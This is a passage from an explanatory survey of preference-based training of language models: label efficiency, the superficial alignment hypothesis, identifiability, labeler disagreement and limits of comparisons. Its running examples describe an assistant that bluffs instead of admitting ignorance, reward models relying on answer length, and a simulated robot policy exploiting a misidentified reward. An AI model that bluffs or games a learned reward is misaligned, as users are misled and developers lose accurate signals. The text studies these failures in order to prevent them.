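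Picking the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than picking at random. The two rules that selected pairs with a large difference in quality produced a better policy with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full original dataset. The rule with no judging gave the best policy and the worst reward model, so a pair can be useful for DPO training even if its label provides no new information about preferences.

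Asghari and colleagues avoid this conflict by using different pairs to train the reward model and the policy. Their method requests labels for uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then trains the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which need no labels. This may be why choosing the most uncertain pairs worked in their method but not in DPO.

Even for reward models, the most useful pair depends on the goal. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend varied answers with moderate differences in reward. With a single feature and a single weight to learn, the information in one label is

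$$p(1-p)\,(\Delta\phi)^2$$

where *p* is the win rate and Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features. Nearly identical answers make the second factor small, and a very one-sided pair makes the first factor small. The product is largest at a lead of about 2.4, or a win rate of 92%.

If the goal is only to predict the winner of every pair, near-ties should get more labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes labeling the pair whose margin of error exceeds its estimated lead by the most. Suppose there are 16 pairs, and labels for one pair reveal nothing about the others. Fifteen have a lead of 1, and one has a lead of 0.2, which is a 55% win rate. Reducing the uncertainty of every pair equally takes about 16/0.2² = 400 labels, before constants and logarithms. The proposed rule takes about 16 + 1/0.2² = 41, because it stops labeling a pair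 once the winner is clear.

### Which bandit predictions hold up

Bandit theory predicts that adaptive collection saves labels because it stops comparing options once their rank is clear. The 2024 experiment supports this for reward models. Double Thompson sampling concentrated on answers that could still be the best, and its advantage over random pairs grew as the required performance rose. The results for online RLHF also fit the prediction that fresh answers improve coverage. But in Melikidze and colleagues' results, the predicted savings did not carry over to DPO, where methods designed to find the best answer did worse than random pairs.

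Neither Google DeepMind experiment tested the central prediction that halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed, because neither varied the gap. Nor did either use a stopping rule with a stated failure probability. The effect of very lopsided preferences is also uncertain. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* finds the exponential dependence on the range of rewards, described earlier, in all previous online methods, including active ones. This dependence matters most for questions with objectively correct answers. Newer methods such as *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) favor answers whose lead is still uncertain given the comparisons so far.

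### Waiting for labels and biased samples

With 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. If people need an hour to label each batch, the labeling takes 13 days of continuous work, and if they need a day, it takes most of a year. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the waiting by collecting larger batches and updating less often, so many people can work in parallel. The amount of computing also rises, because the policy in Asghari and colleagues' experiment generates about 32 answers for every label.

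Labelers may have to wait while the system prepares the next question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes this problem and warns that the most informative questions can be hard to answer. A system that selects difficult pairs may therefore get noisier labels than a simulator suggests. Labelers also differ in reliability, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that choose both the pair and who labels it.

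Adaptive selection also biases the data. Zhao and Jun's confidence calculation is valid only if the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier labels. Their algorithm therefore collects a second set of labels for the chosen pairs before computing the final reward model, which roughly doubles the number of labels in its main phase. Win counts also become unreliable, because an answer that the system keeps comparing with strong rivals will lose more often than one it compares with weak rivals.

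For the same reason, the labels no longer show how often users prefer one behavior to another in ordinary use. To measure that, a developer needs a separate random sample. About 1,000 independent comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

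## Why behavior can change after a few thousand comparisons

Theoretical bounds for reward models are often in the hundreds of thousands of comparisons. With 4,096 equally important features, the estimate was 409,600, ignoring constant factors. Yet in experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones.

The labels contain very little information. At 70% reliability, a label supplies at most 0.119 bits about which answer is better, so 4,000 labels supply at most about 475 bits, the storage needed for 59 characters of plain text. At 55% reliability, the maximum falls to about 29 bits. By comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits.

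Behavior can change after a few thousand comparisons partly because pretraining leaves only a few likely ways of answering a question, while worst-case bounds have to cover every preference a model could represent. Training also uses the full text of the compared answers, which can contain far more information than the labels.

### Choosing among behaviors the model already has

Choosing among 16 options takes 4 bits, so 475 bits could in principle settle 118 such choices. More realistically, each choice takes a tournament of 225 labels, so 4,000 labels would settle about 17. In the favorable case, where the effective dimension is low, the model already treats questions about organ builders and old house prices as the same kind of question, so the labels from one tournament could change its replies to both.

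Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this kind of change *elicitation*. The model could already produce the behavior within a practical number of attempts, and training makes it more frequent. Training that adds a behavior the model could not previously produce within that number of attempts is *creation*. The definition needs a practical limit because a language model gives almost any string of words some probability, however small.

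Elicitation can look sudden because the odds of the preferred answer rise steeply as the KL weight β gets smaller, so a modest preference can turn a rare reply into the usual one. Suppose a model admits ignorance 10% of the time and bluffs otherwise. If admitting ignorance earns a reward 0.85 higher than bluffing, it becomes the more common reply once β falls below 0.39. That threshold drops to 0.18 if the model starts at 1%, and to 0.12 if it starts at 0.1%.

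The labeled pairs still have to include the rare reply. If the model admits ignorance 1% of the time, 4,000 random pairs of its answers contain about 79 with one reply of each kind, which is more than enough to identify the better reply if the labels are 70% reliable. At 0.1%, they contain only about eight. A few thousand comparisons can therefore be enough for a behavior that appears once in a hundred replies, but probably not for one that appears once in a thousand, unless the developer looks for it.

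Li and Liu offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they give no standard way to measure what is within a model's reach. They do point out that a large gain after training doesn't show whether training elicited an existing ability or created a new one.

Pretraining data affects which behaviors a few thousand comparisons can produce. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining aimed at better alignment raised base models' scores on alignment benchmarks and left the models less misaligned after later training. Two developers could therefore get different results from the same 4,000 comparisons if their models started with different tendencies.

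### What the compared answers add

In DPO, each comparison moves the model's weights along a direction that depends on the full text of both answers. This direction is the change that would make one answer more likely, minus the change that would make the other more likely. The label determines only whether the weights move forward or backward along it. If 70% of the labels are right, 30% of the moves go the wrong way, and the average move is 40% as large as it would be with perfect labels.

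*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far a language model could compress its own training data. A set of 395,000 worked mathematics problems in that data came to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per problem. If each answer in a preference dataset contained as much information, the 8,000 answers in 4,000 comparisons would hold about 600,000 bits, more than a thousand times as much as the labels. The true figure could be higher, because the mathematics set was expanded from a much smaller one and is probably more repetitive than ordinary answers.

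The answers in a comparison give the model new information only if they come from somewhere else. When the current policy writes both answers, a program with access to that policy could reproduce them from the prompts and a random seed, so the only outside information is in the prompts and labels. Asghari and colleagues trained their policy this way with fewer than 20,000 labels, so most of their result must depend on behaviors that the starting model could already produce.

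The reasoning version of Olmo 3 is close to the opposite case. All 200,000 labels follow one rule, that the larger model's answer wins, so anyone who knew the rule could fill them in without reading the answers. Whatever the model learned about good answers came from the text of the answers.

### From LIMA to a measurable hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, under which a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for that later training.

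To test this, they trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no comparisons. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%. It beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

These thousand examples contained a lot of text, about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The amount of text may matter even when the number of examples stays the same. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues simply took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. Models trained on these consistently beat models trained on more carefully selected examples. However, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 judged the results, and language models often rate longer answers higher.

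*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further and made a base model behave like an assistant using only examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Other researchers found that changing a small share of a model's parameters could be enough. These results all seemed to support the hypothesis, but they measured different things. Nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format" precisely enough to say what would count against it.

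Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these terms with the length of a computer program. A task *T* consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its *task complexity* at a score of *q* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches an average score of at least *q*. *Conditional task complexity* is the same length when the program can also use a trained model with weights θ:

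$$C(T,q)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge q\}$$

$$C(T,q\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P\text{ with }\theta)\ge q\}$$

The hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large but the second is small once θ is a pretrained model. Neither "small" nor "a good enough score" has a fixed boundary, so the researchers plot size against score.

### How short the programs are

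They tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion) on school mathematics problems, English-to-French translation, and instructions with checkable rules, such as writing only in lowercase. No method can compute the shortest possible program, so they built many programs and kept the best for each length. Some programs stored a compressed prompt, some stored training examples and trained the model on them when run, and others stored changes to the model's weights.

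Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model to 72.2%, and one of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Following the checkable rules as well as possible took a program of about 1.25 megabytes. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model used about 24 terabytes of text.

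The shortest programs are close in size to the information in a few thousand labels. Most of them stored prompts, and the code for running a prompt took 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program stored a prompt, that prompt took only about 650 bits.

The researchers also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million to reach its best score on the checkable rules. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score. Post-training had made the same performance much easier to reach. The post-training data included training material for both tasks, which may explain part of this change.

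Program length measures only the finished program, not the data or the search that produced it, so it can't be read as a number of comparisons. A short set of weight changes may come from training on all 395,000 mathematics problems. Supplying 1.2 million bits through labels alone would take more than 10 million comparisons at 70% reliability, but far fewer examples would be needed if their texts supplied most of the bits. The post-training that shortened the programs was also large, using about 180 gigabytes of text for Olmo 3.

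The three tasks are also skills. A model can translate well or avoid commas on request without tending to be honest when a false answer would please the user. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call models "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with research on AI safety. Their results make it plausible that a short program could produce a model that admits ignorance, but the researchers didn't test this.

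### Moving alignment into the last layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. They froze everything in a Llama 2 base model except the final layer, which turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into probabilities for the next token, and trained that layer to match the predictions of Llama 2's chat version. They reasoned that any resulting improvement could not depend on new processing in the earlier layers.

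| Model and test | Base model | Base with new final layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 7 billion, true and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 7 billion, harm score (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 13 billion, mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 13 billion, true and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| 13 billion, harm score | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

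The new final layer recovered all of the improvement in safety, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in mathematics. It nearly matched the chat model in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the base and chat models differed most, but matched later tokens less closely. In one problem, the modified model set out the steps like the chat model but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model got 694.

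"Superficial" here describes where the change is, not how much information it contains. The smaller model's final layer has about 131 million weights, which take up around 2 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the final layer produced neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what that layer can do.

A new final layer can produce refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones only if the frozen layers already represent some difference between them. The safety result therefore relied on distinctions the model had learned in pretraining, so it also doesn't show that the model's understanding of harm is shallow.

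The same experiments show limits to what a small number of examples can do. Training the 7-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised its harm score from 3.84 to 4.63. Only 13 of those examples showed how to turn down a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues' model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### A few words at the right moment

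Another way to test how much has to change is to leave the base model unchanged and supply a few words as it writes. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a large base model write until its most likely next token had a probability below 30% or 40%. A much smaller model with alignment training then supplied one word, such as "Sure," and the base model continued. The small model wrote about 10% of the tokens.

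| Average score on 11 benchmarks | Large base model | Small aligned model | The two together | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The most extreme case was a task that required joining the last letters of several words. The Gemma base model got 6.7% right and the small aligned model got 4.7%, but together they got 86%. The base model could evidently do the task once the inserted words led it to work step by step.

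*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) repeated the experiment to measure how the words affect a model's range of possible continuations. It used the *branching factor*, which is *e* raised to the average uncertainty (entropy) per token. A branching factor of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Alignment training typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

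The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write most of each answer and an 8-billion-parameter aligned model supply single words when the larger model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor then fell quickly toward the level typical of aligned models, although it fell more slowly on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment training mainly steers a model onto narrow paths already available after pretraining.

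The branching factor does not measure meaning, as the paper acknowledges. A model that always invents the same organ builder and a model that always admits ignorance could have the same low value. The number of inserted words can also understate what the small aligned model contributed. If the base model is about to answer the organ question and the aligned model inserts "Unfortunately", that one word may decide whether the answer is honest. Choosing it well depends on what the aligned model learned in its own training.

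Comparisons may also account for only part of the visible change between a base model and a finished assistant. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

### Where more data keeps helping

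The main challenge to the hypothesis comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance kept rising, roughly in proportion to a power of the number of examples.

They also sorted the mistakes Llama 3 models made on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors leveled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 and 2,700 examples. An evaluation that mainly measures style would therefore make training look complete long before the model stopped improving.

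One of their comparisons shows how large this effect can be. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet when asked which answers were better, GPT-4o chose the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24%. GPT-4o did prefer the better-trained model on multi-step questions, so win rate doesn't always mislead, but the result is a serious warning about using it to measure a quick improvement.

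Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis, as they define it, doesn't require performance to level off early. A short program can reach a good score even if a slightly better score takes much more information. Their results fit this, because programs far larger than 151 kilobytes hardly improved on 78.4% in mathematics. The reply answers the objection, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the original claim that a small set of examples is enough.

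Both findings could hold for the assistant with 16 ways. It might settle on how to word an admission after 100 examples, but keep getting better at recognizing which questions call for one over thousands of examples. These experiments used example answers rather than comparisons, so the numbers may not apply to comparisons.

### What a fast change can show

Suppose a model is trained on 4,000 comparisons between its own answers, and it goes from usually bluffing to usually admitting ignorance. The labels contained too little information to describe a new disposition in detail, so they must have strengthened a behavior the model could already produce.

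The comparisons may have strengthened a phrase, so that the model now begins with "I don't know" whenever a question mentions a village church. Or they may have strengthened a distinction from pretraining between facts the model has learned and facts it has not, which now affects what it tells the user. A few hundred bits would be enough to select either one. Slow learning wouldn't show that the model had acquired a value, since arithmetic also improves slowly and is not a value. To find out which the comparisons strengthened, a developer has to test the model on questions unlike those in the training data.

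## Checking what the labels cannot tell apart

A model that starts admitting ignorance after a few thousand comparisons may have learned to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, or it may only have learned a phrase. Sometimes the labels fit both explanations equally well, and more labels of the same kind will never show which is right. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of comparisons would be enough to find a reward that leads to the same behavior as the true one. Some ambiguity is harmless under this definition, such as the unknown constant in Bradley–Terry scores. It matters when two explanations fit the same labels but lead to different behavior on new questions.

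### When every honest answer is also the short one

Suppose every plain admission in the dataset is short and every bluff is long. An answer scores *a* points for admitting ignorance and *b* points for being short. The admission then outscores the bluff by *a* + *b*, and we can infer from a 70% win rate only that this sum is about 0.85.

| Explanation | *a* (honesty) | *b* (brevity) | Short admission beats long bluff | Long admission beats short bluff |
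|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers want honesty | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Labelers want brevity | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 30% |
| They want both equally | 0.425 | 0.425 | 70% | 50% |
| They want honesty and dislike short answers | 1.25 | −0.40 | 70% | 84% |

With 10,000 labels of the original kind, the developer would know the sum to within about 0.04 but would still know nothing about how it divides between the weights. Training produces a particular split anyway. If the fit penalizes large weights, the split is equal regardless of what the labelers wanted, because an equal split minimizes the sum of the squared weights.

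The last column shows how to separate the explanations. The developer can pair a short bluff ("Henry Marsh, 1874.") with a long admission that explains what the parish records and the county archive might contain. Labelers pick the admission 70% of the time if they care only about honesty and 30% of the time if they care only about brevity. Both rates are 20 percentage points from an even split, so the 38 labels calculated earlier for a single pair are enough. The hard case, where the rates are 55% and 45%, takes 600. It is better to spread these labels over many prompts than to ask everyone about the same organ, since any one pair may have other peculiarities.

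Pairs that set the two features against each other require far fewer labels than pairs that vary only one. If both answers admit ignorance and only their length differs, the short one wins 50% of the time under the honesty explanation and 70% under the brevity explanation. Those rates are half as far apart as when the features are opposed, so telling them apart takes about 150 labels instead of 38. A mixture of motives also requires more labels. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.25, the long admission wins 59% of the time, and it takes about 200 labels to establish that honesty matters more.

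If one ordinary pair in 100 has a long admission and a short bluff, a developer who relies on chance to find such pairs has to buy about 3,800 comparisons to get 38 useful ones.

In real preference data the longer answer usually wins, as it did in the Stack Exchange votes, so the last row of the table may be the most realistic. Balancing the data by length is a crude remedy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that it weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labelers had good reason to want a longer answer.

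Even with well-designed pairs, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether people preferred an answer or were in a hurry and picked the one that looked more familiar. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward multiplied by the labeler's attention, plus a default unrelated to reward. A log-odds of 0.85 could come entirely from the reward or entirely from the default. For any set of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win rates exactly, so a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't help. A developer would have to change how people label, for example by having some of them check the facts before choosing.

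### High test accuracy with the wrong reward

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor check here because they normally contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues showed that this accuracy can be very misleading. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, labeled using a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

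| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. "Close to the mouth" and "as far back as possible" therefore fit the labels about equally well, and the policy learned to move the spoon toward the back of the person's head. The learned reward gave this behavior a higher score than the behavior of the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimization did not cause the error.

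Removing irrelevant inputs from the reaching task greatly improved the policy. A developer can't remove length or tone from text, but can vary them deliberately. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute that ought to matter. Rewriting an answer can accidentally change other attributes, so the method adds pairs labeled as ties. For example, it pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie, which trains the reward model to give no credit for bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

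### The reasons people give

A label can also reflect a motive unrelated to the value the developer cares about. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) examined this with PRISM, the dataset of human scores mentioned at the start. Participants in PRISM were asked to have some conversations about values or controversial subjects, and to explain in their own words why they preferred some answers to others. The study used 200 randomly chosen participants with at least three such conversations. A language model, GPT-5.4, read the explanations for 775 conversations and marked which of seven reasons appeared in each.

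Agreement with the user's values appeared in 11.4% of the explanations, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness, 29.5% for factuality and 17.4% for fluency, and an explanation could give several reasons. GPT-5.4 also listed the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers, so the researchers could check whether people mentioned values more often when the answers' values differed more. The share of explanations mentioning values rose from 5.7% in the quarter of cases with the smallest difference to 15.5% in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9% in the third and 10.4% in the quarter with the largest difference.

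These are the reasons people gave, and the researchers don't claim that they caused the choices. Someone who writes that an answer was "more helpful" may mean that it respected their beliefs, and style may have swayed someone who cites values. Each explanation also covers a whole conversation, so 11.4% is not the share of comparisons that values decided. That share is probably lower in ordinary data, because these conversations were about values and controversies, while the two answers in an ordinary comparison seldom differ much in the values they express.

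Suppose values decide 11.4% of labels and the rest are random with respect to values. If people pick the better way in 70% of the value-driven labels, the overall win rate is only 52.3%, and settling one pair takes about 2,900 labels instead of 38. A developer who knew which labels were value-driven could keep only those and would need to collect about 330. Recording reasons could therefore reduce the number of labels needed almost ninefold. But if other motives consistently lead people to pick the bluff, more labels would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

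Yao and colleagues recommend asking about values directly. For their dataset, over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose and ranked the values relevant to a situation, then wrote the response they thought appropriate. A language model judged 95.3% of the responses consistent with the stated values. It still judged 84.5% consistent after the researchers swapped the top two values, so the first result is only modest evidence that the ranking guided the response. The dataset does show that an answer alone is not enough to identify someone's priorities. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the first prioritized accuracy and the second public order. They could easily disagree about a true report that causes panic.

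### Who wants what

A pooled win rate can hide indifference as well as firm disagreement. The three populations below all produce a 70% win rate when each person labels a pair once and must choose a side.

| Population | Two different people disagree | Same person disagrees with their earlier choice | Would choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the admission 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
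| 70% always pick the admission, 30% always pick the guess | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick the admission, 60% have no preference and toss a coin | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The developer should respond differently to each. More labels would help in the first population, while the second calls for different answers for different users, and many people in the third don't care. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. Having the same person judge a pair twice reveals lasting disagreement through a simple relation:

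$$\text{disagreement between people} - \text{disagreement with oneself} = \tfrac12\,\tau$$

Here each choice counts as +1 or −1, and τ is the variance between people's average choices. τ is 0 in the first population, 0.84 in the second and 0.24 in the third. Offering a "no preference" button reveals the share of people who have no preference. A developer needs data on both τ and this share to distinguish all the possibilities.

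If τ and the no-preference share each lie at least 0.2 from the levels at which the developer would act differently, the bound that guarantees 5% error on one question requires about 15,300 ordinary labels, 3,830 repeated pairs and 240 labels with the extra button. Clear cases need far fewer labels. For example, if six people repeat a comparison and all make the same choice again, the first population is already unlikely, because it would produce this result only 4% of the time.

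If two equally large groups have exactly opposite tastes, every pair of answers splits 50–50 however many people respond, just as it would if nobody had a preference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers this case and shows that asking each person to pick a favorite from three answers can remove the ambiguity. Suppose three replies lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a scale of bluntness, and one group's score rises by 2 for each step while the other's falls by 2. The middle reply then gets only 12% of the choices, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent, and about 130 responses are enough to tell the two cases apart. The general result assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that the answers vary enough, and that the number of users is unlimited.

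When labelers differ, a Bradley–Terry fit still ranks answers by Borda score, not by average score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how this can hurt a minority. In its hypothetical example, most users of a college-advice chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, which helps the majority slightly and harms a minority a great deal.

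An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with, so the way the developer samples answers can decide the outcome even with unlimited labels. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with two groups where raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers wins. They also estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that some change in the sampling would alter the ranking for 20% of the questions.

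An earlier example showed that one anonymous label per user can't reveal average scores, and Shirali and colleagues prove this for a wide class of preference models. Some information about the labelers restores part of what is missing:

- Linking pairs of labels from the same person lets the developer estimate how much people's leads vary and partly correct DPO for it.
- Getting a label from every type of user on every pair allows DPO to find the right policy, but only if it discards every pair on which the types disagree. With more than three types, no loss of this kind can use the discarded labels.
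- Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores uses all the labels, at the cost of more training.

Discarding disagreements can waste most of the labels. If two types pick the admission 90% of the time and a third picks it 10% of the time, all three agree on only 9% of pairs, so each usable pair takes about 33 labels. In a test with three simulated types of user, the method raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. The simulated types differed only in the length they preferred, and real differences are harder to sort into types.

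### How much better?

Comparisons can fail to show how strong a preference is, even when all labelers agree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that this prevents comparisons from reliably producing the best model, however many there are. They assume that later training is pure elicitation, meaning it only changes which of its existing ways of answering the model uses for which questions. They also assume that the model can't tell all kinds of question apart, so it has to use the same way of answering for some of them. The labels in their analysis are noiseless, unlimited, and available for any two ways of answering any question.

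Suppose three kinds of question look the same to the assistant. Its guess happens to be right on the first two and wrong on the third. The table follows the structure of an example in the paper, with values chosen for illustration.

| Way of answering | Value on each kind of question | Total | Value on each kind, alternative case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
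| Guess with a warning to check it | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Plain admission | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

The guess with a warning is the best choice in one case and the worst in the other, even though every comparison on every question comes out the same in both. Standard RLHF picks the confident guess in both cases because that guess wins the most comparisons. The general theorem covers any pretrained model and any training method that uses only such labels. For some set of values, the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways. With 16 ways, the factor is at least 4 times an unspecified constant.

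The main reply is that real labels are noisy, and the noise depends on how strong each preference is. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the size of each lead can be estimated from win rates, so enough labels would distinguish the two cases in the table. Zhao and colleagues answer that nobody can verify this relation between noise and value. They also prove a stronger limit, which grows in proportion to the number of ways, for a version in which an answer's chance of winning is its value divided by the sum of both answers' values. In that version, doubling both values leaves the win rate unchanged, so nobody can tell from the labels which questions matter most.

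Their doubt about noise is well founded. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), who prove a similar impossibility result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The win rates are almost equal, even though the medical advice matters far more. How predictable a choice is depends on how easily people can see the difference as well as on how much it matters.

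Still, the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that any given method fails for some objective, which may not be the developer's own. It also depends on the model being unable to tell the questions apart. If the assistant could recognize the third kind, it could guess on the first two and admit ignorance on the third, for a total of 3. Comparisons alone would be enough to teach it to do this. Developers would therefore have less need to measure strength if the assistant were better at recognizing its own ignorance.

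The paper's practical evidence is about reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Pro compared two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one that rechecked earlier steps and one that didn't, and usually preferred the one without rechecking. Rechecking helps on hard problems, but it seems unnecessary when the model gets the problem right anyway, as does a warning attached to a correct guess. However, the judge was a language model, and human labelers might mind rechecking less.

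A few direct measurements of preference strength can supply much of what comparisons miss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of scores that grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The labelers said this took only 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison, but no money changed hands, so the amounts may be unreliable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses judgments of whether each answer meets two fixed standards of quality. If scores follow a normal distribution, these two yes-or-no judgments determine both an answer's average score and how much opinions of it vary, which comparisons alone do not.

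### Before buying more labels

A developer can look for all of these problems with a small part of the labeling budget:

1. List what else separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, such as length, tone, formatting and opening words. Where a feature nearly always accompanies the desired behavior, write pairs that set the two against each other. Testing five features with a 1% chance of error on each takes about 290 labels if the better answer wins 70% of the time, and about 4,600 if it wins 55%. Features that nobody thought to list remain untested.
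2. Test the current reward model by rewriting chosen answers. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralizes the formatting, length or tone of a chosen answer while keeping its content, then checks whether the model still scores it above the rejected one. This needs no new labels. Frequent reversals mean that the model relies on surface features, although they don't show what the labelers wanted.
3. Ask for a written reason on a random sample. About 430 explanations are enough to estimate a share near 11% to within 3 percentage points. If few mention the intended value, a narrower question will do more good than a larger order.
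4. Have 100 people judge the same pair twice, several days apart, and offer other labelers a "no preference" button. The repeats measure self-agreement to within about 10 points. If people agree with themselves much more than with each other, keep labeler identities in the dataset and decide whose preferences count before training.
5. Ask how much the difference matters on a sample that includes rare, serious errors, such as a wrong drug dose. If the strongest preferences fall on questions that the model confuses with harmless ones, add scores for those questions or train the model to tell them apart.

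## Testing whether the change carries over to new situations

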